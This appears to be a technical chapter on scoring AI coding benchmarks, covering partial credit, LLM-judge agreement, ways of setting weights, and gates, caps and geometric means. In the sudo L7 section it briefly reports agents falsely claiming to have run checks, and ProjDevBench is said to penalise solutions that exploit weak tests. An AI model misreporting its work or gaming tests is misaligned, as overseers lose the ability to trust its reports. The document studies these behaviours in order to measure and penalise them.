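The simplest way to give partial credit for tests is to score the fraction that pass. Suppose the import command has 20 hidden tests: 8 for its options and file formats, 7 for its error messages, and 5 that check whether a failed import leaves the database unchanged. Patch P passes all but the last 5. Patch Q handles failed imports correctly but prints vague messages, so it fails the 7 message tests.

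| Scoring rule | Patch P | Patch Q |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tests passed | 15/20 = 0.75 | 13/20 = 0.65 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted groups | 0.40 | 0.80 |

P has the higher fraction even though it still leaves the database half full, which the project wanted to stop. This is because the author happened to write 15 tests of easier behaviour and only 5 of the difficult part. The number of tests on each behaviour in effect sets its weight, which few test authors consider. Ten more tests of the options would raise P's score to 25/30, or 0.83, without any change to its code.

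All-or-nothing scoring avoids this mistake and is closer to the decision a maintainer has to make. But it gives P and Q the same score as an empty patch. If a task is so hard that every model fails it, the results can't show which model came closest.

The last row of the table is a compromise. The designer groups the tests by behaviour, gives each group a weight, and awards the weight only if every test in the group passes. With weights of 0.6 for failed imports and 0.2 each for options and messages, P scores 0.40 and Q scores 0.80. This method applies the atomic-item rule to tests. It takes more work because someone has to decide which tests belong together and how much each group matters.

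*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold instead. In this benchmark, models build whole web applications from a written description. A browser agent, which is a language model that clicks through web pages, then tests each application by following workflows such as creating an account, writing a post and signing out. It marks each step as a pass or a fail. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed, and an application's score is the share of its workflows that pass. The researchers chose this threshold to forgive minor errors. They did not pool the steps from all workflows because successes elsewhere could then make up for a broken core step.

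The 90% threshold prevents that between workflows, but only partly within one. The workflows average about 10.5 steps. A workflow with 9 or fewer steps fails if any step fails, but one with 10 can fail a step and still pass, even if that step is the most important. Many core failures will also break the steps that follow, which limits the problem. To rule it out, a designer can name the steps that must succeed and apply the 90% rule to the others.

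### Does a simpler scale make judges more reliable?

Many designers prefer binary items because they expect graders to agree on them more often. The best-known figures come from outside programming. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied long research reports by AI systems, using 2,593 items written by people. Language models and human annotators marked each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The study measured their agreement with macro F1, which averages how well the models' verdicts match the humans' at each level, with 1 as a perfect match. Agreement was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels, and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two.

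But the two-level results came from merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied", so much of the rise in agreement is automatic. Suppose a judge and a human give the same mark on 6 items out of 10, and on 3 of the other 4 one chooses "partially" and the other "not". After the merger they agree on 9 out of 10, though neither has graded more carefully. Two graders who picked among the three levels at random would agree 33% of the time before the merger and 56% after. Merging also discards the distinction between a partial success and a failure, which may be what the designer wanted to know.

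The three systems finished in the same order whether items were graded on three levels or two. They scored 0.677, 0.664 and 0.566 on three levels, and 0.615, 0.597 and 0.487 on two. Three systems are too few to show that partial credit never affects a ranking, but a designer who only needs to rank systems may lose little by dropping the middle level.

The wording of the items mattered at least as much as the number of levels. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand and rephrase the human-written items, agreement on the two-level scale fell by 19 to 22 points, enough to cancel the gain from merging levels. Adding a few short examples to each item raised agreement by 1 to 3 points.

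In *OpenBioRQ*, a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, Jeong (2026) found an even larger improvement without using binary items. When language models judged answers on a few abstract dimensions, the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.35, where 1 means that two judges put the answers in the same order. Jeong then had a model write five to eight concrete criteria for each question and froze the list before grading, and the correlation rose to 0.82. Each criterion still had three levels (met, partial and not met), so the gain must have come from giving all the judges the same specific criteria. Jeong did not test whether the models' scores agreed with those of human experts.

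*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) provides some evidence in favour of graded scales. In the study, 12 graduate students and six language models scored 150 items from six text benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score, which is 1 when the scores are identical, was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. Agreement was therefore highest on the coarsest scale but lowest on the middle one.

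The study shows that people and models can agree well on a graded scale, but it didn't test a yes-or-no scale, so it doesn't show that 0 to 5 is better. It also allowed fractional scores, such as 3.5. Agreement varied a lot by subject. On the 0 to 5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.582 for judging the quality of summaries. Judging whether code is readable seems closer to judging a summary, so the pooled figure of 0.853 is probably too high for it.

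Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, tested binary and graded items on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The judge matched the reference label exactly 87% of the time on the one binary item, factual accuracy. On four graded items, it matched exactly 38% to 58% of the time and was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Because there was only one binary item, the difference could reflect its subject rather than its format, so they don't treat either format as the better default. They recommend binary items where there is a defensible threshold and graded items where the degrees are meaningful.

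Exact agreement also makes graded items look less reliable than they are in a weighted score, because a wrong binary verdict changes the score by the item's full marks, while a one-level error on a 0 to 4 scale changes it by a quarter of them. Suppose a judge gets the exact level half the time, misses by one level 40% of the time and misses by two levels 10% of the time. The average error is 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.15 of the item's marks. A judge that is right on 87% of binary verdicts has almost the same average error, 0.13.

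Splitting an item into smaller ones doesn't always help either. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting language models to grade student essays, biology work and attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. A single rubric with a description of each possible score did best. Breaking the rubric into weighted sub-criteria consistently did worse, and adding up binary items had no consistent advantage. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4.1. A language model also wrote the sub-criteria, which may have made them worse, as with the rephrased items in RESEARCHRUBRICS. Experts had graded the essays with one overall score from 1 to 6, so a judge using the same scale had an advantage.

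Together, these studies support specific criteria much more strongly than yes-or-no ones. A sensible default for code is a yes-or-no item wherever a maintainer could say what would make them reject the patch, and a graded item for qualities such as readability. The designer should test both formats on a sample of real patches, because none of these experiments scored code.

### How well judges agree about code

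The best figures for code come from *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 284 tasks in which agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests or reorganise code without changing what it does. A language model marks each rubric item yes or no, and the work must meet every mandatory item to pass. On 200 gradings, agreement between human graders and three language models, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. Across 1,306 judgments by three models, kappa for each pair of models was between 0.74 and 0.84.

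The judge also gave the same verdict in all five separate runs on 99.2% of 510 item gradings. That test covered only answers to questions about code, so the result may not hold for patches. Repeatability is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a judge can misread an item the same way every time. A majority vote over repeated runs would not correct that kind of mistake.

Much of this agreement probably comes from careful preparation. Three experts reviewed every task, and the team removed any item that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The judge's instructions also deal with a common source of false failures. If an item says to move code into a shared package "such as" a certain folder, a different folder still counts. A designer who writes items quickly and skips the review probably won't get the same level of agreement.

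Binary verdicts can be very unreliable with the wrong judge. In Vibe Code Bench, three people and four language models tested 18 applications with 1,401 steps in total. Pairs of people agreed on 88.6% to 93.6% of the steps. Three of the models agreed with the people on about 85% to 86%, but GPT-5.2 did so on only 36.1%. A coin toss would agree on about half, so GPT-5.2 must have made a systematic error. The error could have come from how it operated the applications or how it judged them, since it had to do both.

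GPT-5.2 programmed well, tying for third place among the 16 models that built applications for the benchmark. Skill at writing software is therefore a poor guide to which model will judge well, and Tran and colleagues chose their judge by its agreement with people.

### How a judge's errors reach the total

A wrong verdict on a binary item changes the total by the item's full weight. The first example scored patches A, B and C with weights of 0.50 for correctness, 0.25 for quality, 0.15 for scope and 0.10 for the build. If quality is instead a single binary item, which B and C meet and A does not, the totals are 0.900 for B, 0.850 for C and 0.675 for A. If the judge wrongly fails B on quality, B drops to 0.650 and goes from first place to last. A judge that is wrong 14% of the time, roughly the disagreement rate of the better models in Vibe Code Bench, would wrongly fail about one good patch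 in seven.

Splitting quality into five items worth 0.05 each makes such a large error much less likely. One wrong verdict would then lower B only to 0.850, the same score as C. If the errors were independent, the chance of five wrong verdicts would be 0.14 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 18,600. But a judge that misunderstands the code may fail several items at once, so the real chance is higher. The average loss for a good patch stays at 0.035, since 0.14 × 0.25 equals 5 × 0.14 × 0.05.

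Averaging over many tasks removes much of the random variation, but it leaves a bias. Let q be the share of a model's patches that really meet the item, f the rate at which the judge fails good patches, and p the rate at which it passes bad ones. The share that the judge passes is then

q(1 − f) + (1 − q)p

If two models face the same error rates, the errors multiply the gap between them by 1 − f − p. Suppose 80% of one model's patches and 60% of another's meet an item with a weight of 0.25. The true gap in the total is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.050. With f and p both at 0.14, the factor is 0.72 and the measured gap is 0.036, so the better model still leads. With f and p both at 0.64, which would give 36% agreement, the factor is −0.28 and the worse model would lead by 0.014.

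Unequal error rates are harder to notice. If the judge is biased against the better model's style and wrongly fails 24% of its good patches instead of 14%, the measured gap falls from 0.036 to 0.016. Grading more tasks would only make that misleading figure look more precise. A designer can catch the problem by having people mark a sample of patches from each model on the most heavily weighted items, then calculating f and p separately for each model.

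## Setting the weights

The weights determine how much gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. With weights of 0.50 for correctness and 0.25 for quality, a gain of 0.2 on quality offsets a loss of 0.1 on correctness, whether or not the designer considered that trade. Most benchmark designers set the weights by asking experts. They can also infer them from decisions people have already made, or weight all criteria equally.

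### Asking experts

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how experts set weights. Its benchmark has 129 tasks, reconstructed from requests that real users made to coding agents. An LLM judge grades the finished work 0, 1 or 2 on 11 dimensions. To choose the dimensions, the researchers read the reasons people had given for preferring one piece of AI-written code to another. Of these reasons, 58.5% concerned whether the requested functions were present, 33.8% whether the code ran, and 4.6% how hard it would be to repair.

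The researchers didn't use these percentages as weights, which was sensible. They show how often a concern comes up, and a rare fault can still be disastrous. Instead, experts divided the total between three groups and gave each dimension a priority within its group:

| Group | Dimension | Priority | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (50%) | Requirement implementation | 45 | 22.5% |
| | Code execution | 40 | 20.0% |
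| | Data authenticity | 15 | 7.5% |
| Code quality (35%) | Robustness | 20 | 10.0% |
| | Readability | 15 | 7.5% |
| | Architecture | 15 | 7.5% |
| | Time and memory use | 10 | 5.0% |
| | Repair cost | 10 | 5.0% |
| User experience (15%) | Interface and interaction | 15 | 7.5% |
| | Information presentation | 10 | 5.0% |
| | Feature richness | 5 | 2.5% |

A dimension's final weight is its group's weight times its share of the group's total priority. Code quality has a weight of 0.35 and its priorities add up to 70, so robustness, with a priority of 20, has a final weight of 0.35 × 20/70 = 0.10.

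Setting weights in two stages stops a group's total weight from growing just because it has more items. Suppose the experts add documentation to code quality, with a priority of 30. Robustness drops from 10% to 7%, but the weights for accuracy and user experience stay the same. If all the priorities were in a single pool, code quality would grow from 35% to 43% of the total.

The weakness of this method is that it includes no test of the weights. A different panel might have chosen 60, 25 and 15, and the method provides no way to tell which panel was right.

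Weights are also useful only if the grades they multiply are accurate. To calibrate the judge, two people separately graded 56 pieces of work, and the researchers clarified the anchors where the two graders disagreed. A third person then reviewed the work and both sets of grades and chose a reference grade for each piece. The judge started with the same rubric as the humans, but its grades didn't match the reference grades well enough, so the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to specify what evidence to look for and where one grade ends and the next begins. They didn't change the weights or the reference grades.

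The calibrated judge agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether a grade should be zero, about the same as the human graders. It did much worse on exact grades. Cohen's kappa, averaged across the dimensions using the rubric's weights, was 0.173 for the judge and 0.542 for the humans. The comparison favors the humans because the third person had seen their grades. Kappa between the two human graders was only 0.341.

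For code quality, the judge's kappa averaged 0.070. Kappa can be low when almost all the work deserves the same grade, so this figure may overstate the problem. Even so, 35% of the total score depends on grades that match the human reference little better than chance.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the rubric could help improve code. They turned each low grade into a repair instruction, had the same model revise its work, and graded the result again. Across 19 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that lets the model edit files and run commands), the average score rose by 10.05 points out of 100. The largest gain was 19.28 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the models received only the original request a second time, they still gained about 4.3 points on average, so the feedback itself accounted for a little under 6 points.

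This is decent evidence that the rubric can be used to find faults a model can fix, but it isn't evidence for or against the weights. Accuracy, code quality and user experience improved in all 19 combinations, so any split of the weights among the three groups would have produced a gain. The feedback and the final grades also came from the same judge and rubric.

Another oddity is that code execution is exactly 2.0 points below requirement implementation in all 38 sets of detailed scores, before and after revision. Grading the two criteria separately would almost never produce such a constant gap. The detailed scores therefore can't be used to check the weights within a group, and the benchmark's other figures deserve some caution.

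*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler scheme. Agents build whole programs for 20 tasks, mostly in C++. Tests determine 80% of the score, and a code review determines the other 20% by checking for problems such as forbidden libraries and solutions that exploit weak tests. The paper's brief justification is that working code should matter most, but breaking the rules should lower the score.

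Because the scheme has only two weights, its trade-offs are easy to check. One point on the tests is worth four on the review. A program that passes every test with a forbidden library and gets zero on the review would score 80, while one that follows the rules and gets 75 on the tests and 95 on the review would score 79. A designer who finds that ranking unacceptable has reason to change the weights. The review seems fairly reliable, with a kappa of 0.710 between the LLM judge and humans on whether a program broke a rule.

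*AgentX* (2026) describes a system that writes code for the recommendations in the video app Kuaishou. It scores each coding job on eight types of failure, with weights from 6% to 22%. The three that the team considers most severe hold 58% of the total:

- The agent invents a data field that doesn't exist (22%).
- The agent needs extra rounds of repair to match the plan (18%).
- A person has to step in (18%).

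These weights suit a company that wants code written without human help. A patch that ends up perfect can still score only 82 out of 100 because an engineer stepped in once. The score is therefore poor for comparing finished patches, since it also depends on how the agent produced them. The severity grades don't explain the exact percentages, since the three failures in the middle grade have weights of 8%, 10% and 12%.

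### Asking about a stated range

An expert's answer to "How important is quality?" depends on the range of quality they have in mind. One maintainer might compare unreadable code with excellent code, while another might compare decent code with slightly better code. They could give quality very different weights even if they would agree about every actual patch.

Swing weighting avoids this by stating the range. It comes from decision analysis, the study of how to make choices with several objectives, for which Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is a standard text. The procedure is:

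1. For each criterion, write down the worst and best levels that patches are likely to reach.
2. Imagine a patch at the worst level on everything. Choose the one criterion you would most like to raise to its best level, and give that improvement 100 points.
3. Give every other improvement points in comparison. One that is half as valuable gets 50.
4. Divide each number by the total to get the weights.

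Suppose the patches in a benchmark pass between 90% and 100% of the tests, and their quality scores range from 0.2 to 0.8. A maintainer decides that going from the worst to the best quality is worth 100 points and that going from 90% to 100% of tests passed is worth 50. Dividing each by the total of 150 gives quality a weight of 2/3 and correctness a weight of 1/3. These weights apply to scores rescaled so that 0 is the worst level in each range and 1 is the best.

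To use the original scores instead, the designer divides each weight by the width of that criterion's range. Correctness becomes 0.333 / 0.1 = 3.33 and quality becomes 0.667 / 0.6 = 1.11, or 0.75 and 0.25 when scaled to add up to 1. The maintainer's judgement therefore gives quality twice the weight of correctness on the rescaled scores but a third of its weight on the original scores, even though both versions rank every patch the same way.

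A designer can use the same reasoning to test existing weights. In ProjDevBench, the 16 combinations of agent and model scored from 46.3 to 76.7 on the tests and from 62.5 to 89.3 on the review. With weights of 80% and 20%, going from the lowest score to the highest adds 24.3 points to the weighted total for the tests and 5.4 for the review. The designer can ask a maintainer whether the first improvement matters four and a half times as much as the second, which is a much clearer question than whether tests should count for 80%.

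Swing weights need updating when the ranges change. If next year's models all pass at least 98% of the tests, fixing the remaining failures will be worth less than 50 points, and the designer will have to ask the maintainer again. Imagining the extremes also takes some effort, so it helps to show the maintainer a real patch from each end of the range.

### Comparing two criteria at a time

People often find it easier to say which of two things matters more than to put a number on either. In the 1970s, the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed a way to turn such comparisons into weights. Yang, Pan and colleagues apply his method to rubrics in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), using a language model to make the comparisons.

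The model compares every pair of criteria twice, in both orders, because the order can affect its answer. If it prefers the same criterion both times, that criterion counts as a fixed number of times more important, for example twice. If its answers conflict, or it has no preference, the two count as equal. Suppose it ranks correctness above quality, quality above scope, and correctness above scope:

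| | Correctness | Quality | Scope | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Quality | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Scope | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.20 |

The weights are the principal eigenvector of this table, the one set of positive numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. With three criteria, a shortcut is to take the cube root of the product of each row and divide it by the sum of the three cube roots. For correctness, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 2 is 1.59, and dividing by the sum, 3.22, gives a weight of 0.49.

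Comparisons can also contradict each other. If the model rates correctness above quality, quality above scope, and scope above correctness, the weights can all come out as 1/3, even though it never rated any two criteria equal. Saaty's consistency ratio measures how inconsistent the comparisons are. When the ratio is too high, Yang and colleagues show the model its earlier answers and have it compare every pair again. They keep the new answers only if the ratio falls.

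The method was tested on six benchmarks of paired answers, none specifically about code. The test measured how often the answer marked as better in the benchmark got the higher score. With equal weights, this happened in 58.3% to 80.5% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. Pairwise weights raised that by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, 2.6 on average. Two of the method's settings were chosen separately for each benchmark, which probably helped a little, though the gains hardly depended on the exact ratio.

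When the model assigned all the weights at once, its weights did only about 0.2 points better than equal weights on average, and they did worse on two of the six benchmarks. Designers often ask a language model for weights this way, and these results suggest that it helps little.

Pairwise comparison suits binary items, because their range is always the same. With graded items, asking which matters more has the same flaw as asking how important quality is, unless the designer states the levels. The fixed ratio is also a limitation, because two criteria with a ratio of 2 always get weights of 2/3 and 1/3, whether the first matters slightly more or vastly more. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Eleven criteria need 110 per round, which is practical for a language model but not for a busy maintainer.

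### Fitting the weights to outcomes

If people have already judged some patches or models, a designer can look for the weights that best reproduce their judgements. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; first titled *Vibe Checker*) did this with two criteria. The benchmark adds explicit instructions to existing programming problems, such as a maximum line length or a required documentation format. Each of the 30 kinds of instruction has a script that checks whether the code follows it. A model gets one score for passing the tests and another for following the instructions.

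They combined the two into a weighted mean, tried different weights, and compared the results with ratings from LMArena, a site where people see two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Its coding section has more than 800,000 votes. The comparison included up to 31 models.

On realistic programming tasks, the combined score matched people's votes best when following instructions had a weight of 40%, judged by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The best weight was 70% by Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models. Zhong and colleagues call the best mix for programming-contest problems very similar. For both kinds of task, the best mix matched the votes clearly better than either score alone.

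The scores differed more when used separately. On the realistic tasks, the instruction-following score's Spearman correlation with the votes was over 0.1 higher than the test score's. On contest problems, the test score was clearly better. This makes sense because contest entrants mainly need a correct answer, while code in a real project has to follow the project's conventions.

These results support including more than tests in a score, but they don't settle what the weights should be. The best weight moved from 40% to 70% when only the measure of agreement changed. The researchers also chose the best mix using the same models on which they reported its correlation, which makes any mix look somewhat better than it is. LMArena voters compare two answers in a chat, so they may not value the same things as a maintainer who has to keep working with the code.

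*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) fitted weights to test results. The goal was to predict from the early part of an agent's work whether it would succeed, to avoid paying for attempts that would fail. For each task, a language model wrote a list of weighted criteria, such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug. The criteria were usually sensible, but the model tended to give too much weight to secondary behaviour and too little to the main way attempts failed.

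A search program then adjusted the weights one at a time, keeping at most six above zero, to find the set that best matched the test results. To stop it from relying on tiny differences in the grades, Yao and colleagues ran it on 200 altered copies of the data, in which each grade had a 20% chance of moving up or down by one level. For pairs of attempts with different test results, they measured how often the better one got the higher score. On 3,410 pairs not used to set the weights, better weights alone raised this rate from 66.41% to 72.88%, which removed about a fifth of the errors.

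The improvement would probably be smaller on new attempts, because the test pairs were made from attempts that had also been used in the fitting. If the fitted pairs place attempt A above B and B above C, the search already has most of the information it needs to put A above C. A fairer test would exclude some attempts from the fitting entirely.

Choosing which outcome to fit the weights to is a more basic problem. Weights fitted to test results will favor whatever predicts passing the tests. That was the purpose here, but a score meant to cover what tests miss must be fitted to a different outcome, such as maintainers' decisions to merge. Data on these decisions is scarce. The 296 patches in METR's maintainer study might be enough to fit three or four weights, but certainly not a separate set for every task.

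### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes published *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, which is still the best-known argument against putting much effort into choosing weights. It collected examples, such as predicting how well graduate students would do, in which equal weights predicted new cases about as well as carefully fitted ones, and sometimes better. Experts still had to choose what to measure and know whether higher or lower values were better.

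Part of the explanation is that fitted weights pick up accidents in the sample, especially a small one. Equal weights can't do that. The other part is that changing the weights often barely changes the totals. Suppose there are k criteria with the same spread, and every pair has the same correlation r. If the weights w_i add up to 1, the correlation between the weighted total and the equally weighted total is

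√[(r + (1 − r)/k) / (r + (1 − r) × sum of w_i²)]

For the weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 used for patches A, B and C, the sum of the squares is 0.345, which gives:

| Correlation between criteria | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 |

When patches that do well on one criterion usually do well on the others, equal weights give almost the same totals as unequal ones. The choice of weights matters a great deal if patches that do well on one criterion tend to do badly on another.

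Both situations occur with code. In the first-round results for the nine models that Shi and colleagues ran with the Claude Code harness, the correlation between accuracy and code quality was 0.96, and giving the three groups equal weights would only swap the models in seventh and eighth place. But those results are averages over many tasks, where a strong model tends to be strong at everything. Among individual patches for the same task, criteria such as thoroughness and scope often conflict, so their correlation can easily be negative.

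The effect of equal weights also depends on how the designer divides up the criteria. If all 11 dimensions in Trace2Eval had the same weight, code quality would get 45% of the total because it has five dimensions, and accuracy would get 27%. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two answers name the capital of France, and the wrong one scores higher under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing. A designer who wants equal weights should therefore apply them to groups of criteria that deserve equal influence rather than to each item on the list.

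Even large differences in weight may not fix a total that looks wrong. In one Trace2Eval task, GLM-5.2 had to add a login service to an existing program, and its first attempt didn't compile. With equal weights on all 11 dimensions, the attempt scores 47 out of 100. The expert weights, which give accuracy nearly twice as much influence, only lower the score to about 43. The code still earns credit for being readable and efficient, and no sensible set of weights would remove all of that credit. If broken code should score close to zero, the designer has to change how the dimension scores are combined.

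### Stated weight and effective weight

A criterion can affect a ranking only if the scores on it differ. If every model passes all the tests, correctness has no effect on the order, even with a weight of 90%. Multiplying a criterion's stated weight by the standard deviation of its scores gives a simple estimate of its effective weight.

Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.50 and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 because most models pass nearly all the tests. Quality has a weight of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A difference of one standard deviation in correctness changes the total by 0.50 × 0.03 = 0.015. A difference of one standard deviation in quality changes it by 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, which is two and a half times as much even though quality has half the weight.

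The spread of models' scores changes each criterion's influence more in some benchmarks than in others. Trace2Eval gives accuracy, code quality and user experience weights of 50%, 35% and 15%. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the nine models' scores on that criterion, then converting the results to shares, gives about 52%, 27% and 21%. User experience has more influence than the experts intended because the models differ most on it. In ProjDevBench, the same calculation gives shares of 82% and 18%, close to the stated weights of 80% and 20%.

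This calculation treats each criterion separately, although criteria often rise and fall together. In *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013), Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli instead measure a criterion's importance by how much of the variation in the total knowing that criterion alone would explain. When the relationship is a straight line, this is the square of the correlation between the criterion and the total. They examined six composite scores, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that stated and actual importance often differed greatly. In many cases, because of the correlations between criteria, no set of positive weights could have produced the stated importance.

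Measured by squared correlation, user experience alone explains about 82% of the variation in the nine models' totals, despite its 15% weight. Models that score well on it mostly score well on the other criteria too, so its score is a fair guide to the total even though it doesn't cause 82% of the differences. The product of weight and spread is better for measuring what a criterion adds to the total, and the squared correlation is better for checking whether the total adds much information beyond a single criterion's score.

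A designer who wants the effective weights to match the stated ones can divide each score by its standard deviation before weighting. This is risky if a score's spread is small. For correctness to have twice the influence of quality in the example above, its weight on the original scores would have to be ten times that of quality (0.91 against 0.09). Trivial differences in test results would then decide the ranking. The standard deviations also depend on which models are in the comparison, so adding one weak model could change every model's score.

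The mismatch is often justified, because if the models really are almost equally correct, quality should decide between them. But an unreliable judge can also spread the scores out, and its errors then get the extra influence. Grading the same patches twice shows how much of the spread comes from inconsistent grades. If the spread reflects differences in the code but the criterion still seems to have too much influence, the designer can ask the swing question again, using the range that the models actually covered.

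## Combining the items: sums, gates, caps and products

Patch C beats patch A under the original weights (0.50 for correctness, 0.25 for quality, 0.15 for scope and 0.10 for the build), even though C fails its type check. C's good marks on other criteria make up for the failure, an effect called compensation.

Letting a high score on one item compensate for a low score on another is often reasonable. If one patch has clumsy variable names and another edits a few more lines than it needs to, a reviewer would weigh the two faults against each other. Compensation becomes a problem when a single fault makes a patch unusable.

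Raising the weight of the important item doesn't solve this. Suppose the designer wants every patch that builds to beat every patch that doesn't. The worst patch that builds gets nothing for the other items, so its total equals the weight of the build. The best patch that doesn't build gets full marks on everything else, for a total of 1 minus that weight. The build would therefore need more than half of the total weight, and an empty patch would score over 0.5 just for building. The designer also couldn't give the same protection to a second requirement, such as passing every test, because two items can't both have more than half of the weight.

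The alternative is to keep the weights and change the rule that combines the items. This table applies six rules to the three patches:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.775 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| Build as a gate | 0.775 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Full correctness as a gate | 0.775 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 0.5 for a failed build | 0.775 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.717 | 0.871 | 0 |
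| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

B ranks first under every rule except the one that requires full correctness. A ranks last under the weighted mean but beats C under every other rule.

### Gates

A gate multiplies the weighted mean by 1 if the patch meets a requirement and by 0 if it doesn't. If the gate requires the patch to build, C's score falls from 0.800 to 0 and the other two patches keep theirs. If the gate requires full correctness, only A keeps its score. A benchmark that counts only patches that pass every test would also count only A.

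The designer also has to decide whether a gated item keeps its weight. If correctness is a gate and still counts for 0.50, every patch that passes gets that 0.50. If the build is a gate too, no patch that passes both can score below 0.60. A's score of 0.775 includes 0.600 from these two gates. If the gates carry no weight, quality and scope get weights of 0.625 and 0.375, and A scores 0.625 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.44. Removing the gates' weight separates the passing patches more clearly, but it makes the score harder to compare with an ungated one.

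A gate can test something other than whether the code works. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) describes 60 tasks in which an agent receives a vague request, such as "Make this faster", and has to notice what the request leaves out. Engineers wrote 1,287 criteria for the tasks and sorted most of them into four levels of severity. An attempt passes only if it fully meets every criterion in the top two levels. The tasks have 374 of these gates, about six each, and 203 (54%) are unrelated to functional correctness.

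Many of the gates concern honesty. Of the 90 criteria on truthful reporting, 66 are gates, so an agent can fix the problem and still fail because it claimed to have run a check it never ran. Under a weighted mean, the agent would lose only one item out of a typical 22. Heiner and colleagues compare such a false claim to an overstated claim in a colleague's report, which makes a reviewer doubt everything else in it. This is a good reason to use a gate, because good marks elsewhere can't make up for a fault that casts doubt on them. But two agents could submit identical code and get different results because of their closing messages, so a designer who only wants to compare patches should leave such items out.

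The sudo L7 leaderboard shows only the share of attempts that pass every gate. The other 913 criteria don't affect that share, although the benchmark also calculates a weighted score that gives partial credit. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 52.2%, and 13 of the 19 models scored 18.9% or lower.

### Caps

A cap is milder than a gate. It limits the total to a fixed ceiling when a specified failure occurs, and leaves totals below the ceiling unchanged. With a ceiling of 0.5 for a failed build, C drops from 0.800 to 0.500. C then ranks below A and B but still gets partial credit, which seems fair for a patch that may need only a corrected type annotation.

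*Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, 2026) combines caps with a gate. In this benchmark, a model sees an image, such as a chart or a circuit diagram, and writes a program that redraws it. If the program crashes, times out or produces no valid image, it scores zero. Otherwise, a language model that can read images compares the two pictures and grades four categories from 0 to 5, and the total is the weighted sum of these grades. A cap limits the total if the grade for either of the first two categories, which cover the most important aspects of the image, falls below a threshold. Some kinds of image have further caps for severe errors.

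The caps deal with errors that change what a picture means. Suppose a model redraws a network diagram perfectly, except that all the arrows point the wrong way. With invented weights of 0.35 for the nodes, 0.30 for the connections, 0.20 for the labels and 0.15 for the layout, and grades of 5, 1, 5 and 5, the weighted sum is 3.8 out of 5. That is high for a diagram that shows every connection backwards. A cap of 2 would give a more sensible score.

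Caps have two weaknesses. They affect only patches that score above the ceiling, so a poor patch with a total of 0.45 loses nothing extra when its build fails, while C loses 0.300. They also create ties. If someone improves C's quality from 0.8 to 1.0 while its build still fails, its score stays at 0.500. Multiplying the total by a penalty factor avoids both problems. With a factor of 0.6, C gets 0.480, the improved C gets 0.510, and the poor patch drops to 0.270. However, a factor doesn't guarantee any particular maximum, so the designer has to check how high a failing patch can still score.

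A threshold on a graded item also makes the total jump. If the cap applies whenever quality is below 0.5, a judge's choice between 0.49 and 0.51 may decide whether the patch's total is 0.50 or 0.85. Yes-or-no items that a script can check are therefore safer triggers for a cap than grades from a judge.

### Products and the minimum

The weighted geometric mean limits compensation gradually. It raises each item's score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

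G = s_1^w_1 × s_2^w_2 × ... × s_k^w_k

The weights have to add up to 1. For patch A, the weighted geometric mean is 1.0^0.50 × 0.4^0.25 × 0.5^0.15 × 1^0.10 = 0.717. The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary weighted mean, and the gap grows as a patch's scores become more uneven. The gap is only 0.004 for patch B, whose scores are all fairly close together, but 0.058 for patch A because of its low marks for quality and scope.

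A small gain on an item raises G in proportion to the item's weight divided by its current score, so a gain counts for more where the patch is weak. For B, that ratio is 0.50/0.8 = 0.63 for correctness and 0.25/0.9 = 0.28 for quality, so a small gain in correctness raises G more than twice as much as an equal gain in quality. A's correctness is already perfect, so its ratio is 0.50, while the ratio for quality is 0.25/0.4 = 0.63. A small loss of correctness would therefore lower A's G less than an equal loss of quality, even though correctness has twice the weight. Under the weighted mean, a change in correctness would count twice as much as an equal change in quality for every patch.

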